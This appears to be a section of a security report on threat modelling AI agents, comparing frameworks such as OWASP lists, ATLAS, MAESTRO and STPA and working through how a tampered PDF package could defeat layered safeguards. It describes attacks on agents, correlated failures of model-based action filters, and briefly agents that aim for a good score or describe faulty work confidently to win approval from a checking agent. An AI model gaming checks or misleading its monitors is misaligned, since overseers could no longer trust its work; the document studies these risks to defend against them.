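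The sales director who believes a wrong total falls under Misinformation, and the clerk whom an attacker deceives falls under ASI09. Neither entry clearly covers the clerk who approves the eightieth request without reading it. NIST's generative AI profile comes closer. Its "human-AI configuration" risk includes automation bias and over-reliance, as well as the opposite problem, in which people distrust a system that is right. But the profile is a governance document, and a security team that works mainly from OWASP's lists and ATLAS may never read it.

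ATLAS covers this gap only narrowly. One of its techniques is manipulating the parts of a model's answer that make it look trustworthy, such as its citations. ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, so it includes this technique but not the reader's tiredness.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, which is binding law, mentions automation bias in Article 14 and data poisoning in Article 15. Both articles apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medical devices. The sales company's assistant would probably not qualify if it only added up sales. It might qualify if the directors used it to judge salespeople and set their bonuses, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems that evaluate workers' performance.

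Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, normally the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the Act also uses for over-reliance. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

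On automation bias, Article 14 requires only that overseers be aware of it, and sets no minimum rate at which they must catch errors. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives little support to the idea that awareness is enough. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

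Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, or attempts to manipulate pre-trained components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

A provider that fine-tunes a downloaded checkpoint therefore has to consider whether someone has tampered with it. Article 15 does not say which checks are enough, which is understandable given how much backdoor scans still miss.

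The same article requires resilience to errors that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. This is the closest the Act comes to addressing cascading failures between agents. The article also requires providers to deal with feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release, where biased output can become new training data.

Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers of third-party components to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. It exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose AI models. A package such as LiteLLM would probably be exempt, so the provider would have to do its own checks.

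The Act was originally due to apply these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Many summaries of the Act still give the older dates, so a company should check the consolidated text before setting a schedule.

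### Old frameworks or new ones?

Security specialists disagree about whether AI needs frameworks of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks. Their main reason is that AI systems are IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks, and face many of the same attacks as other IT systems. As companies build AI into more of their work, it also becomes harder to separate AI risks from other risks. A single process for managing both lets a company apply methods that have proved useful, such as least privilege, monitoring and incident response, and keeps two teams from each assuming the other is responsible.

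The attacks on Cline, LiteLLM and Vercel mostly support this. A company with good control of its credentials would have been much safer in all three cases, whatever it knew about language models.

Leath and Huang argue that older methods such as STRIDE work well when trust boundaries stay fixed, but that agents break this assumption. When an agent receives a message, the model decides whether to read a file, run a command or query a database, and that decision determines which boundaries the message crosses. An attacker can influence the decision through the message itself.

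In one example, an ordinary security scanner correctly flags a line of code that runs a command as a place where an attacker might insert their own. The scanner doesn't show that a model writes the command after reading text from strangers. Poisoned memory makes the link between that text and the command even harder to see, because the harm may come weeks after the message that caused it.

To find such chains, the researchers built a scanner that sorts threats by MAESTRO layer. They ran it on a sample agent that could run commands, handle files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. It found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. Any scanner would catch the most serious threat, an exposed key. Four others were places where data crossed a boundary unchecked. Each looked minor alone, but together they formed a path from a user's message through the model to every tool,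 with no permission check along the way.

This is a useful way to present the danger, but it does not show that the older methods had to miss it. The model's choice of tool changes from one message to the next, but the software always receives the request and runs the tool at the same point in the path. An analyst can draw a boundary there and ask, under elevation of privilege, whether a stranger's text could gain the agent's rights. The remedy, a permission check before each tool runs, is also conventional. Leath and Huang's scanner uses STRIDE-LM and ATT&CK (MITRE's general catalogue of attacks) alongside MAESTRO, so in practice they have extended the old frameworks rather than replaced them.

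The paper also promotes its authors' own scanner, although the scanner is free. It reports critical findings for every agent with tools. That may be true, but a company can't use a rating that every agent gets to decide which one to fix first. The scanner reads code, so it covers only layers 1 to 3. It does not yet cover layer 7, where agents from different organisations interact and where a new framework would add the most.

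The paper makes a stronger case on how to keep a threat model up to date. It suggests scanning every proposed code change and reporting only the threats it would add. A developer who gives an agent an email function would then see the new risks before the change goes live. A team could do the same with STRIDE instead of MAESTRO. The scan would miss changes made outside the code, such as a supplier rewriting a tool's description.

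The agencies concede that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents, that security tools and standards for agents are immature, and that analysing components one at a time is not enough. They also warn that OWASP's 2025 LLM list and ATLAS focus on language models and may not capture some attacks on agents. That warning was already partly out of date, because ATLAS had added its agent techniques in October 2025 and the guidance itself includes OWASP's agentic list in its further reading.

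Some of the dispute arises because the two sides address different questions. The agencies are mainly concerned with who manages AI risk and through which process, while Leath and Huang are concerned with what analysts should look for. A company can keep a single risk register and still add questions about agents to its reviews. OWASP's recent work combines the two approaches in much this way. Its agentic list is new, but its 2026 LLM list, as quoted by Invicti, repeats an old principle of security design when it advises developers to build the system so that "nothing important breaks" if someone fools the model. The Agent Control Standard, which OWASP took over in 2026, is meant to help companies enforce such limits while an agent is running.

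Methods that examine one boundary at a time may not find threats that come from combinations, such as the pair of agents that can leak a record only together. STRIDE can easily miss that threat. Attack trees can represent it and are just as old as STRIDE, so a method's age is a poor guide to what it can handle.

For combinations, the agencies suggest System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when no part fails. Analysts diagram who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller gets. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

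The method treats people and software alike as controllers, so it can describe a reviewer whom the LLM list and ATLAS leave out. For a clerk who approves a procurement agent's payments, the control action is the approval, which causes harm if the account is false. The analyst then asks what feedback the clerk had, and finds that it all came from the agent whose payment the clerk was supposed to check.

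## How much do methods and frameworks miss when tested?

In recent tests, AI-specific methods and frameworks missed many of the threats that researchers checked them against. A threat can be missed because it is absent from a list or because an analyst overlooks it. For example, the sales company's checklist might have no question about vendors' access tokens, or it might have one but the team forgets that the email connector holds such a token. Either miss leads to a breach only if someone steals the token and uses it.

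Three studies from 2025 and 2026 mainly measure gaps in lists. The best evidence on what analysts overlook comes from older experiments with STRIDE.

### Three methods on one company's system

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on a real system from a small or medium-sized company. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports tailored to each customer. It also registers customers and shows results on a dashboard. Its data flow diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. Much of the system comes from suppliers. The company doesn't train its own models but uses OpenAI's through Microsoft's cloud, and other Microsoft services run the workflow.

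To choose the methods, the researchers searched a database of academic papers in June 2025 and got 337 results. Titles and abstracts narrowed these to 137, and reading the full papers left eight. The researchers wanted methods that were designed for generative AI (models that produce text or other content) and that someone had already tried on a case study. Only two met both conditions by their count, so they relaxed the second condition to add another. All three methods date from 2024:

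- The AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) framework lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets such as data and models.
- ADMIn starts from known attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI adds AI components such as prompts to the data flow diagram, and its software suggests threats from ATLAS and an OWASP catalogue.

The researchers applied each method themselves and compared the results with OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications. One of the ten entries, on weaknesses in embeddings, didn't apply to this system.

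| OWASP entry (2025) | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
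| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total out of 9 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

All three methods together would still have found only four of the nine, the same four that ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each found alone. A company that adds a similar method to fill the gaps in its first could do a lot of extra work for very little benefit.

None of the methods gave analysts a way to diagram third-party libraries or other AI-specific supplies, or a list of threats to them. None led the researchers to identify excessive agency or misinformation. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues treat excessive agency as the entry closest to human factors, but misinformation seems at least as close, since it would include a customer who acts on a false market report.

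A "yes" in the table means only that at least one threat matched the entry, not that the method found every kind of prompt injection or poisoning. The matching also involved judgement. The AIaaS framework doesn't name data poisoning, for example, but the researchers counted it as covered because an analyst could record poisoning as tampering. They counted unclear matches as missing.

They also looked only at the four processes that used AI and at no more than 11 of the 27 data flows. With a wider analysis, they might have found more threats, especially to the people who read the reports. The narrow scope probably explains less of the supply-chain gap, because the AI processes themselves depended on a supplier's models.

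### What the developers thought

Seven of the company's developers then rated the three methods on seven criteria, such as whether each one identified important threats and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every one. It was the only method with its own software, which may explain part of its lead. All three methods got their lowest scores for finding threats that involve people.

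The developers had not used any of the methods, but had read a report by the researchers that included the comparison with OWASP's list. Because they had already read about the gap in human threats, their low scores for those threats only weakly confirm it.

The developers also rated the AIaaS framework above ADMIn for finding important threats and for revealing ones they would have overlooked, even though it missed prompt injection, which ADMIn found. The researchers suggest that ADMIn seemed less relevant because much of it concerns attacks on models, and the company doesn't build any. Developers' approval of a method is therefore a poor substitute for checking which threats it covers.

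The developers still learned from the exercise. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services. When asked what would make them adopt a method, they named templates, a short training session and a link to their existing task-tracking software.

This study covered one system and one team, so it shows that these methods can leave large gaps, but not how often such gaps occur in other companies. Newer methods may do better.

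### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Nguyen and colleagues compared many more frameworks, but on paper instead of on a working system. They wrote an 86-chapter description of multi-agent systems, then had a generative AI model go through it, suggest threats and explain why each one differed from those facing a single AI model. The model suggested about 1,700 threats. One professional with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the team revised or removed those that were redundant, inaccurate or off topic.

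The 193 items the team finally scored are broader headings that group specific threats. For example, one item on approval requests covers approval fatigue, hijacked keyboard shortcuts, and systems that carry out a request when nobody answers in time. The researchers scored 16 frameworks on each item, giving 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific remedy.

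OWASP's guidance on agents came first, with 65.3% coverage. This is easy to misread as 65.3% of the maximum score, but it is the share of items that scored at least 2:

coverage = (98 items scoring 2 + 28 items scoring 3) / 193 = 65.3%

The other 67 items scored 1. The average score was therefore:

average = (67 × 1 + 98 × 2 + 28 × 3) / 193 = 1.80

A framework with nothing useful in it would still score 1 on every item, which is a third of the maximum. To correct for this, the scale can be shifted so that 1 becomes 0% and 3 becomes 100%:

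rescaled average = (1.80 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 40%

The table shows the same calculation for the next three frameworks and the one with the lowest coverage. CDAO is an office of the US Department of Defense, and researchers at Amazon Web Services wrote ATFAA-SHIELD.

| Framework | Items with at least moderate guidance | Items with a direct remedy | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's guidance on agents | 65.3% | 14.5% | 40% |
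| CDAO's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% | 33% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% | 33% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% | 31% |
| Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines | 6.2% | 0% | 3% |

The ranking depends on what a company needs. ATLAS addresses fewer items than the CDAO toolkit but has direct remedies for about twice as many. Even the top-ranked framework has a direct remedy for only about one item in seven. No framework reached an average score of 2, which the researchers considered the minimum to expect.

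The paper's summary also states that no framework covers a majority of any single category of threats. That cannot be true if coverage means the same thing as in the 65.3% figure, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all items must cover at least that share of one or more categories. Rescaling the scores doesn't remove the contradiction, because OWASP's guidance averages 2.16 for threats to identity and 2.12 for memory poisoning, both above the midpoint of the scale.

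The researchers may have meant the average across all 16 frameworks. On that measure, the best-covered category was memory poisoning at 1.58, or 29% after rescaling. The weakest was non-determinism, the unpredictability of a model's output and of agents' plans, at 1.23, or 12%. A typical framework therefore covers little of any category, but the best ones cover some categories considerably better.

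### Problems with the scores

The researchers built the list in a way that made it harder for some frameworks to score well. They told the AI model to leave out risks that NIST's publications had already dealt with, then scored NIST's frameworks against the remaining risks. NIST's risk management framework and its attack taxonomy, scored together, reached 48.7%. They would probably have scored higher on a list made without that instruction.

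Another problem is that every item counts equally, even though the item on approval requests contains three specific threats and one on workflows contains at least 125. A framework could also get a 2 for a broad item while ignoring most of the threats under it.

The comparison sometimes sets several documents against one. OWASP's entry combines five publications, including its agentic Top 10 and its material on MAESTRO, so a company that uses only the Top 10 should expect lower coverage. The score for ATLAS appears to be based on its spring 2025 edition, before MITRE added techniques for attacks on agents. Nguyen and colleagues had an expert review the threats, but they describe no independent check of the scores.

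The researchers point out that the threats are plausible, but attackers may never have used them. Every framework scored 1 on the same five items. Three concern specialised planning algorithms that many companies' agents don't use, one concerns attacks that exploit efforts to save computing resources, and the last is a catch-all for "other" risks from trust between agents. It is hard to see how any framework could cover that last item. A low score on such a list is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that a company is in danger.

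### Seventeen gaps in OWASP's multi-agent guide

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt examined one document, OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025). In August 2025 they proposed 17 additional threat classes and judged that the guide did not cover ten and partly covered seven.

The researchers were proposing extensions to the guide, so they chose threats that they thought it lacked. They did not count the threats it already covered, and they describe no scoring procedure, so the result doesn't mean that the guide failed 17 tests out of 17. Some of the classes also overlap. For example, agents that aim for a good score instead of a good result appear under one heading, and the badly designed tests that reward them appear under another.

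The list is more useful as a source of questions. Several threats come from how agents work together, even if each agent behaves as designed. In one, an attacker splits a harmful task between two models so that neither does anything its rules forbid. In another, an agent describes faulty work so confidently that the agent checking it approves it. A security measure can also cause harm. If a filter removes part of a database query to make it safe, the database may return the wrong records or sensitive ones.

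One of the partly covered classes involves both suppliers and people. An attacker could use AI-generated messages to manipulate or blackmail the volunteers who maintain open-source software, on a large scale and over a long period. The researchers compare this with the attack on xz Utils, a widely used compression package. A company that checked only the package's code would miss the pressure on its maintainer.

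OWASP has since published an agentic Top 10 (2025), with entries on privilege abuse and cascading failures that come close to some of the 17 classes. Sotiropoulos and colleagues announced a minor update to the underlying list of threats at the same time. In late 2026, OWASP also released a second version of its guide to securing agentic applications.

The multi-agent guide was still at version 1.0 in November 2026, so a company that reads only that document will find much the same gaps. A company that also uses OWASP's newer publications will probably find fewer.

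### How much STRIDE analysts overlooked

A complete list would still depend on the people using it. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) tested how well 57 master's students could apply STRIDE to an online newspaper system. In the first two years of the study, ten teams analysed a version without security controls. They worked from Microsoft's threat trees, which break the six STRIDE types into specific threats.

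Two security experts decided which of those threats applied to the system and then marked the teams' reports. They used two measures:

- precision = correct threats reported / all threats reported
- recall = correct threats reported / all threats that applied

The students' average precision was 81%, so most of what they reported was correct, but their average recall was 36%, so they missed nearly two-thirds of the threats. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version with login and permission controls, and achieved 76% precision and 31% recall.

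The experts counted only threats that were in the trees the students had, so gaps in the trees don't explain these misses. The true share of overlooked threats may have been higher, because threats missing from the trees weren't counted.

One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats, while another found 8 of 60. The most successful team also reported the most incorrect threats, 15, which suggests it was more willing to write down doubtful ones. Teams that spent longer on the task did not reliably find more. The students seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

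The teams overlooked more denial-of-service threats than any other kind, almost three times as many as they found. The researchers saw no particular threat that everyone forgot. They suspected that the number of entries had overwhelmed the students, since the denial-of-service tree alone had 20. A company that adds entries to its checklist after every gap could run into the same problem.

Professionals might do better than students, and a threat modelling tool, which the teams did not use, might have helped. However, these students had several hours of lectures on threat modelling, while most practitioners had two hours of training or less, according to an article by a Microsoft manager cited in the study.

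*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) compared two teams in industry, one using standard STRIDE and the other using eSTRIDE, a variant that directs attention to the most serious risks. The STRIDE team wrote down 27 threats, but 15 were too vague for the researchers to judge. The eSTRIDE team wrote down 13, all of them correct, and found eight high-priority threats compared with the STRIDE team's four. With one team for each method, the difference could easily be due to the people, but the result does show that a longer list of threats isn't necessarily better.

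Experiments that measure overlooked threats are limited because researchers first need a complete list of threats, which is hard to compile for a realistic system. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, compared analysing each element in a diagram with analysing each interaction between elements. They measured precision and threats found per hour, neither of which shows how many threats the analysts missed.

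None of these experiments involved an AI system, so the 36% recall is not an estimate for AI threat models. It does show that gaps in a list and mistakes by analysts can compound each other:

share of threats found = share on the list × share of listed threats that analysts find

If a list contained half of the relevant threats and a team found a third of those, the team would identify one in six of the relevant threats. These numbers are only illustrative, and experienced analysts will also find some threats that aren't on any list. The wide variation between student teams suggests that adding a second, independent team could help more than giving the same team another checklist.

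### From a missed threat to a breach

Cline was breached even though prompt injection was already at the top of OWASP's LLM list and Khan had reported the weakness, so a better catalogue would not have helped. A specific entry on vendors' access tokens might have helped at Vercel.

Many of the 193 items that Nguyen and colleagues scored may never lead to an attack, and a company has limited time to prepare for them. Records of actual incidents can help it choose which to prioritise. OWASP's 2026 LLM list, which takes such records into account, ranks excessive agency third and supply-chain risks fourth. Bargury said in OWASP's announcement that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Bargury's company sells security for agents and so benefits from attention to this risk, but the ranking gives the claim some independent support.

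Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found no sign of either risk with any of their three methods. Those two gaps therefore deserve attention sooner than, say, a leak through a planning algorithm that the company doesn't use. Incident records also miss some harms. A company can't report a theft it never notices, and a database of security vulnerabilities is unlikely to include a director's decision to close the wrong branch because of a false total.

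## How can one threat model cover components, agents and people?

One threat model can cover components, agents and people if it follows data from the company's suppliers, through its agents, to the person who acts on the result. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried out three methods on an email and market-report system, which is a good example because it is real and fairly small. One process reads the PDFs that customers attach to emails, another handles the emails, a third prepares customers' records, and a fourth writes the reports. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues want future methods to show suppliers' components, the places where a model's mistakes could spread, and the people responsible for checking its output.

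Suppose the company adds these to its diagram (the details from here on are invented). It starts with the free package that converts PDFs to text and the volunteers who maintain it. Then it adds the agents' identities. The PDF agent can read attachments and write to customers' records. The report agent can read the records and save drafts, but only an ordinary mail program can send a report, and only after an account manager releases it. The account manager, who reads each draft beside a preview of the customer's PDF, appears as a process, as the reviewers do in the diagram by Ditz and colleagues. The customer's buyer, who acts on the report, is an outside party.

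### Three questions for each flow

For each arrow in the diagram, the company asks who could change the data, what could act on it, and who would believe it. Here are the answers for six of the flows.

| Flow | Who could change it | What could act on it | Who would believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New package version to the PDF process | The maintainers, or anyone with their publishing token | The installer | The developers who chose the package |
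| Attachment to the PDF process | The customer, or someone posing as the customer | The PDF package and the PDF agent | Nobody yet |
| Text of the attachment to the customer's record | The PDF package and the PDF agent | The report agent | Staff who look up the record |
| Preview of the attachment to the account manager | The PDF package | Nothing | The account manager |
| Draft report to the account manager | The report agent, and anyone who can alter the records | The mail program, after release | The account manager |
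| Released report to the customer | Anyone who controls the mail program's account | The customer's own software | The customer's buyer |

The first question mostly finds threats that STRIDE would also find. The second identifies the permissions an attacker would gain, and the third identifies where a false statement could do harm even if every program stays within its permissions.

The PDF package appears in several rows. It produces both the text that the report agent uses and the preview that the account manager uses to check the agent's work. A team that reviewed only packages or only staff procedures would probably not notice that the account manager's check depends on the same package as the agent's work.

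### From a malicious package to a wrong purchase

Suppose a customer sends in quotes from three cable suppliers and asks how they compare. One supplier has stolen a maintainer's publishing token and released a version of the PDF package that adds 15% to the other two suppliers' prices. The PDF agent saves the altered prices in the customer's record. The report agent compares those prices correctly and identifies the dishonest supplier as the cheapest. The account manager compares the draft with the preview, finds that the prices match, and releases the report. The buyer then orders from the dishonest supplier.

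A filter for prompt injection would find nothing here, because nobody gave the agents an instruction. Suppose the company has two other safeguards: a scan of each new package version, and a filter that compares the prices in the agent's draft with those in the attachment. In words, the attack tree looks like this.

- **Goal:** the buyer places an order because of a false report. This needs all three of the steps below (AND).
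- **Step 1:** a malicious version of the package gets past the scan. The attacker could steal a publishing token, OR put pressure on a maintainer, OR take over another package that this one relies on.
- **Step 2:** the altered prices get past the filter and into the final draft.
- **Step 3:** the account manager releases the draft. This could happen because the preview contains the same altered prices, OR because the account manager doesn't read the draft, OR because the attacker has the account manager's password.

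Suppose the malicious release costs the attacker $20,000, fooling the filter $5,000 and bribing the account manager $20,000. Schneier's method adds the costs of the steps in an AND branch, for a total of $45,000. But the attacker may have to pay only for the release, because the filter and the preview can both rely on the package's text. An ordinary attack tree doesn't show this, so the analyst should write the package's name beside every step it affects.

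### Why separate assessments mislead

Companies use several safeguards so that a system stays safe if one of them fails. This is usually called *defence in depth*, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses how far it depends on the safeguards failing independently.

Suppose three teams each test one safeguard in the market-report system. The scan misses 10% of malicious package versions, the filter misses 10% of altered prices, and account managers miss 20% of wrong reports. If the misses are independent, the chance that an attack gets past all three is:

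0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2%

The multiplication is valid only if the filter does as well against attacks that passed the scan as it did in its own test, and the account manager does as well against attacks that passed both. The table shows what happens when the malicious package also affects the later checks.

| What the package affects | Scan misses | Filter misses | Account manager misses | All three miss |
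|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither later check | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| The preview | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.9% |
| The preview and the text the filter reads | 10% | 80% | 90% | 7.2% |

The last result is 36 times the first, although no team made a mistake in its own test. The account managers' test probably used errors made by the agents, with a correct preview for comparison. If only one wrong report in a hundred came from a malicious package, nobody would notice the account managers missing 90% of those, because their overall miss rate would rise only from 20% to 20.7%.

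The company can also use the joint figures to decide what to fix. In the worst case, halving the scan's miss rate would cut the total from 7.2% to 3.6%. Letting the account manager open the original PDF in separate software would cut the total to 1.6% if the manager's miss rate returned to 20%, and would probably cost much less.

Safeguards can also fail together without sharing a component, because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for how often one part of a process makes an error and another fails to catch it. The same formula works for two checks:

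joint miss rate = first miss rate × second miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how far the same cases are hard for both checks. Suppose two checks catch every altered price in the easier half of the attachments and each miss 20% in the harder half, so each misses 10% overall. Both miss 20% × 20% = 4% of the harder half, which is 2% of the total. Multiplying 10% by 10% gives 1%, and the covariance is the other 1%.

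Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect in filters that decide whether an agent may carry out an action. Two filters based on language models each missed about a tenth of the dangerous actions. Together they missed about one in twenty, whereas two independent filters would have missed about one in a hundred. Choosing models from different vendors made no clear difference. Pairing a model with a fixed-rule filter worked much better than pairing it with another model, and the pair missed about as many dangerous actions as independent filters would.

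Yang also found that a filter's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how much it would add to a group of filters. Extra rules cut the rule filter's misses by a fifth, but the group of model-based filters would have stopped every additional dangerous action those rules blocked. The rule filter also missed about half of the dangerous actions in areas its rules didn't cover, and Yang did not test an attacker who knew the rules and wrote actions to avoid them.

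The way a company organises people's work can remove their independence. Ghanem argues that independence is a property of a pair of checks, so the same person can be independent of one program and not of another. An account manager who sees the filter's "prices verified" label at the top of a draft is no longer an independent check on the filter. The company could hide the filter's verdict until the account manager has recorded their own.

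### Diagrams, stories and control structures

An extended data flow diagram, like the one above, is the easiest way to organise a joint threat model. Developers may already have a diagram, and they can apply STRIDE to it. It works well as an inventory of suppliers, permissions and readers. But each arrow connects only two things, so an analyst still has to notice when several arrows depend on the same package.

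*Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) starts from attack stories instead. (Schneider is a security consultant, not the Schneier who described attack trees in 1999.) The method has eight steps in three phases. In the first phase, the team divides the system into five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents. The team then lists the places where hostile content could enter and follows realistic attacks from zone to zone. In the second, it turns the worst stories into attack trees, labels each step with a risk from OWASP's agentic list, and uses the labels to look up controls. In the third, it tries to defeat those controls with what-if questions. It also checks whether any agent session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

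Schneider writes each story in a fixed form that names the attacker, the goal and the benefit. Here, a story might be: "As a cable supplier, I want the report to overstate my rivals' prices, so that the customer buys from me." The form keeps the discussion specific. The stories also cover chains of steps that a review of one component at a time can miss. Schneider describes an email assistant whose components would each pass a STRIDE review, but an attacker could still lead the assistant through a series of permitted steps to a data leak.

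Schneider asks for at least two independent controls at every high-priority step. In the example, the filter and the account manager both check the prices, but they are not independent controls if both rely on the PDF package. A good what-if question for any control is whether the evidence it uses comes from the component under attack.

An attack tree can also justify a control that no standard requires. In May 2026 OWASP compared its agentic list with AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, and found eight gaps, one of which included emergency shut-off switches. Schneider warns that a company changing its controls to match a standard may remove one whose purpose nobody wrote down. The method's main weakness is that it covers only the stories someone thinks of. Since the stories feature attackers, the team also has to remember to write some about honest mistakes.

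### STPA: software, staff and management in one structure

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for combinations of threats. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps. Analysts name the losses and the dangerous system states that could lead to them, draw who controls what, find the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out why each might happen.

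The drawing shows authority, with instructions running down and feedback running up. Thomas (2019) puts management, human operators and automated controllers in one structure. In the market-report company, management can suspend the service, account managers release or reject drafts, and the report agent decides what to submit.

Here are STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action for three controllers in the example.

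| How the action is unsafe | Report agent submits a draft | Account manager releases a report | Management suspends the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it | No draft arrives before the customer's buying deadline | A correct and urgent report stays in the queue | Reports keep going out after a warning about the package |
| The controller takes it | The draft contains altered prices | The report contradicts the customer's PDF | A false alarm stops reports just before a deadline |
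| The timing or order is wrong | The draft arrives before the latest records have loaded | The report goes out before the filter has finished | The suspension begins after the day's reports have gone out |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply to a single act | Does not apply to a single act | Reports resume before developers have replaced the package |

Each entry describes the real situation, whatever the controller believes about it. The analysts then ask why a careful account manager would release a report that contradicts the PDF. Leveson and Thomas list false feedback as one cause, and in this case the preview is false. For security, they also ask how an attacker could forge, alter or block the feedback, which leads the analysts to the PDF package. Reversing the unsafe action gives the design rule that the account manager must not release a report without comparing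 its prices with a copy of the PDF that the package has not processed.

Leveson and Thomas give the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which no part failed. Its leg sensors gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software registered these signals as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

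Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random, so they would probably object to the percentages in the previous example, which were calculated as if failures were random. Their argument is a good reason not to use 0.2% or 7.2% as a forecast, but the arithmetic still shows that three good test results do not guarantee a good joint result.

They also report that STPA found every cause that older methods of hazard analysis found, and many more, at a lower cost. Leveson created STPA, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Analysts have only recently begun to apply STPA to advanced AI, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied it to AI tools that help with safety analysis, and treated the model, a validation program and the on-call engineer as controllers. One hazard it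 found was a tool emailing a report while validation errors were unresolved, which could easily happen in the market-report system too.

A company can use more than one approach. *Cyber risk assessment in a post IS1 world*, an article from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, says that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) endorses both methods that start from components and methods that start from the whole system. The NCSC had already presented STPA to security specialists in its slides for the *Safety v Security Workshop* (2019). The market-report company could keep the diagram as its inventory, draw attack trees for its few worst outcomes, and use STPA's questions wherever a person makes the final decision.

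### Which threats come first?

Risk managers have traditionally ranked threats by multiplying impact by likelihood. Schneider also considers both, and therefore ranks an attack that requires getting into a data centre as less urgent than one that arrives by email. Microsoft ranks by impact alone, partly because rare events still happen often in a large service, and partly because people can use a low likelihood as an excuse to dismiss severe threats. Leveson and Thomas also rank threats by the losses they could cause.

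The point about large services is really an argument against measuring likelihood per use. A company that estimates how many times a year something will happen has already allowed for the size of its service. A better reason to distrust the multiplication is that the likelihood of an attack is often a guess. Suppose a false market report would cost $500,000 and the company expects one attack through the package every ten years. If the three safeguards are independent, the expected loss is:

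0.1 × 0.002 × $500,000 = $100 a year

Misspelt names in reports occur 40 times a year and cost $50 each to correct, or $2,000 a year, which ranks them above false reports by expected loss. But if the package affects both the filter and the preview, the joint miss rate is 7.2% and the expected loss from false reports is $3,600, so false reports rank higher. Ranking by impact puts false reports first in either case.

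Ranking by impact alone would leave dozens of threats tied for first place, because almost any fault could contribute to a $500,000 loss in some imaginable chain of events. The company could instead sort threats into three or four bands by impact and use likelihood only to order them within a band. Schneider's two attacks might then share a band, with the email attack first.

Microsoft recommends having a response plan for every threat, however unlikely. It recommends automatic controls for frequent failures and says that rare but severe ones may be left to human review. Relying on human review is risky if the reviewers haven't been tested. In Anthropic's study, each tester was shown only one clearly dangerous command, and most testers missed it.

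### Keeping the model small enough to use

A joint threat model can easily grow too large to maintain. The original diagram of the market-report system has 27 flows, so asking three questions about each gives 81 answers. Looking for dangerous combinations in every pair would add 351 checks. Few small companies would do all this work once, let alone repeat it after every change.

The company can avoid most of this work by starting from a few losses and following only the flows that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. They also start with broad categories, such as a flight crew rather than individual pilots, and add detail where needed. Ditz and colleagues note that a data flow diagram can have several levels, so that each drawing stays fairly simple.

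The joint model may need only a page or two. It can record what passes between teams and link to the detailed lists each team already keeps. Software could help keep those lists current. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues suggest extending tools that draw diagrams from source code so that they also read bills of materials.

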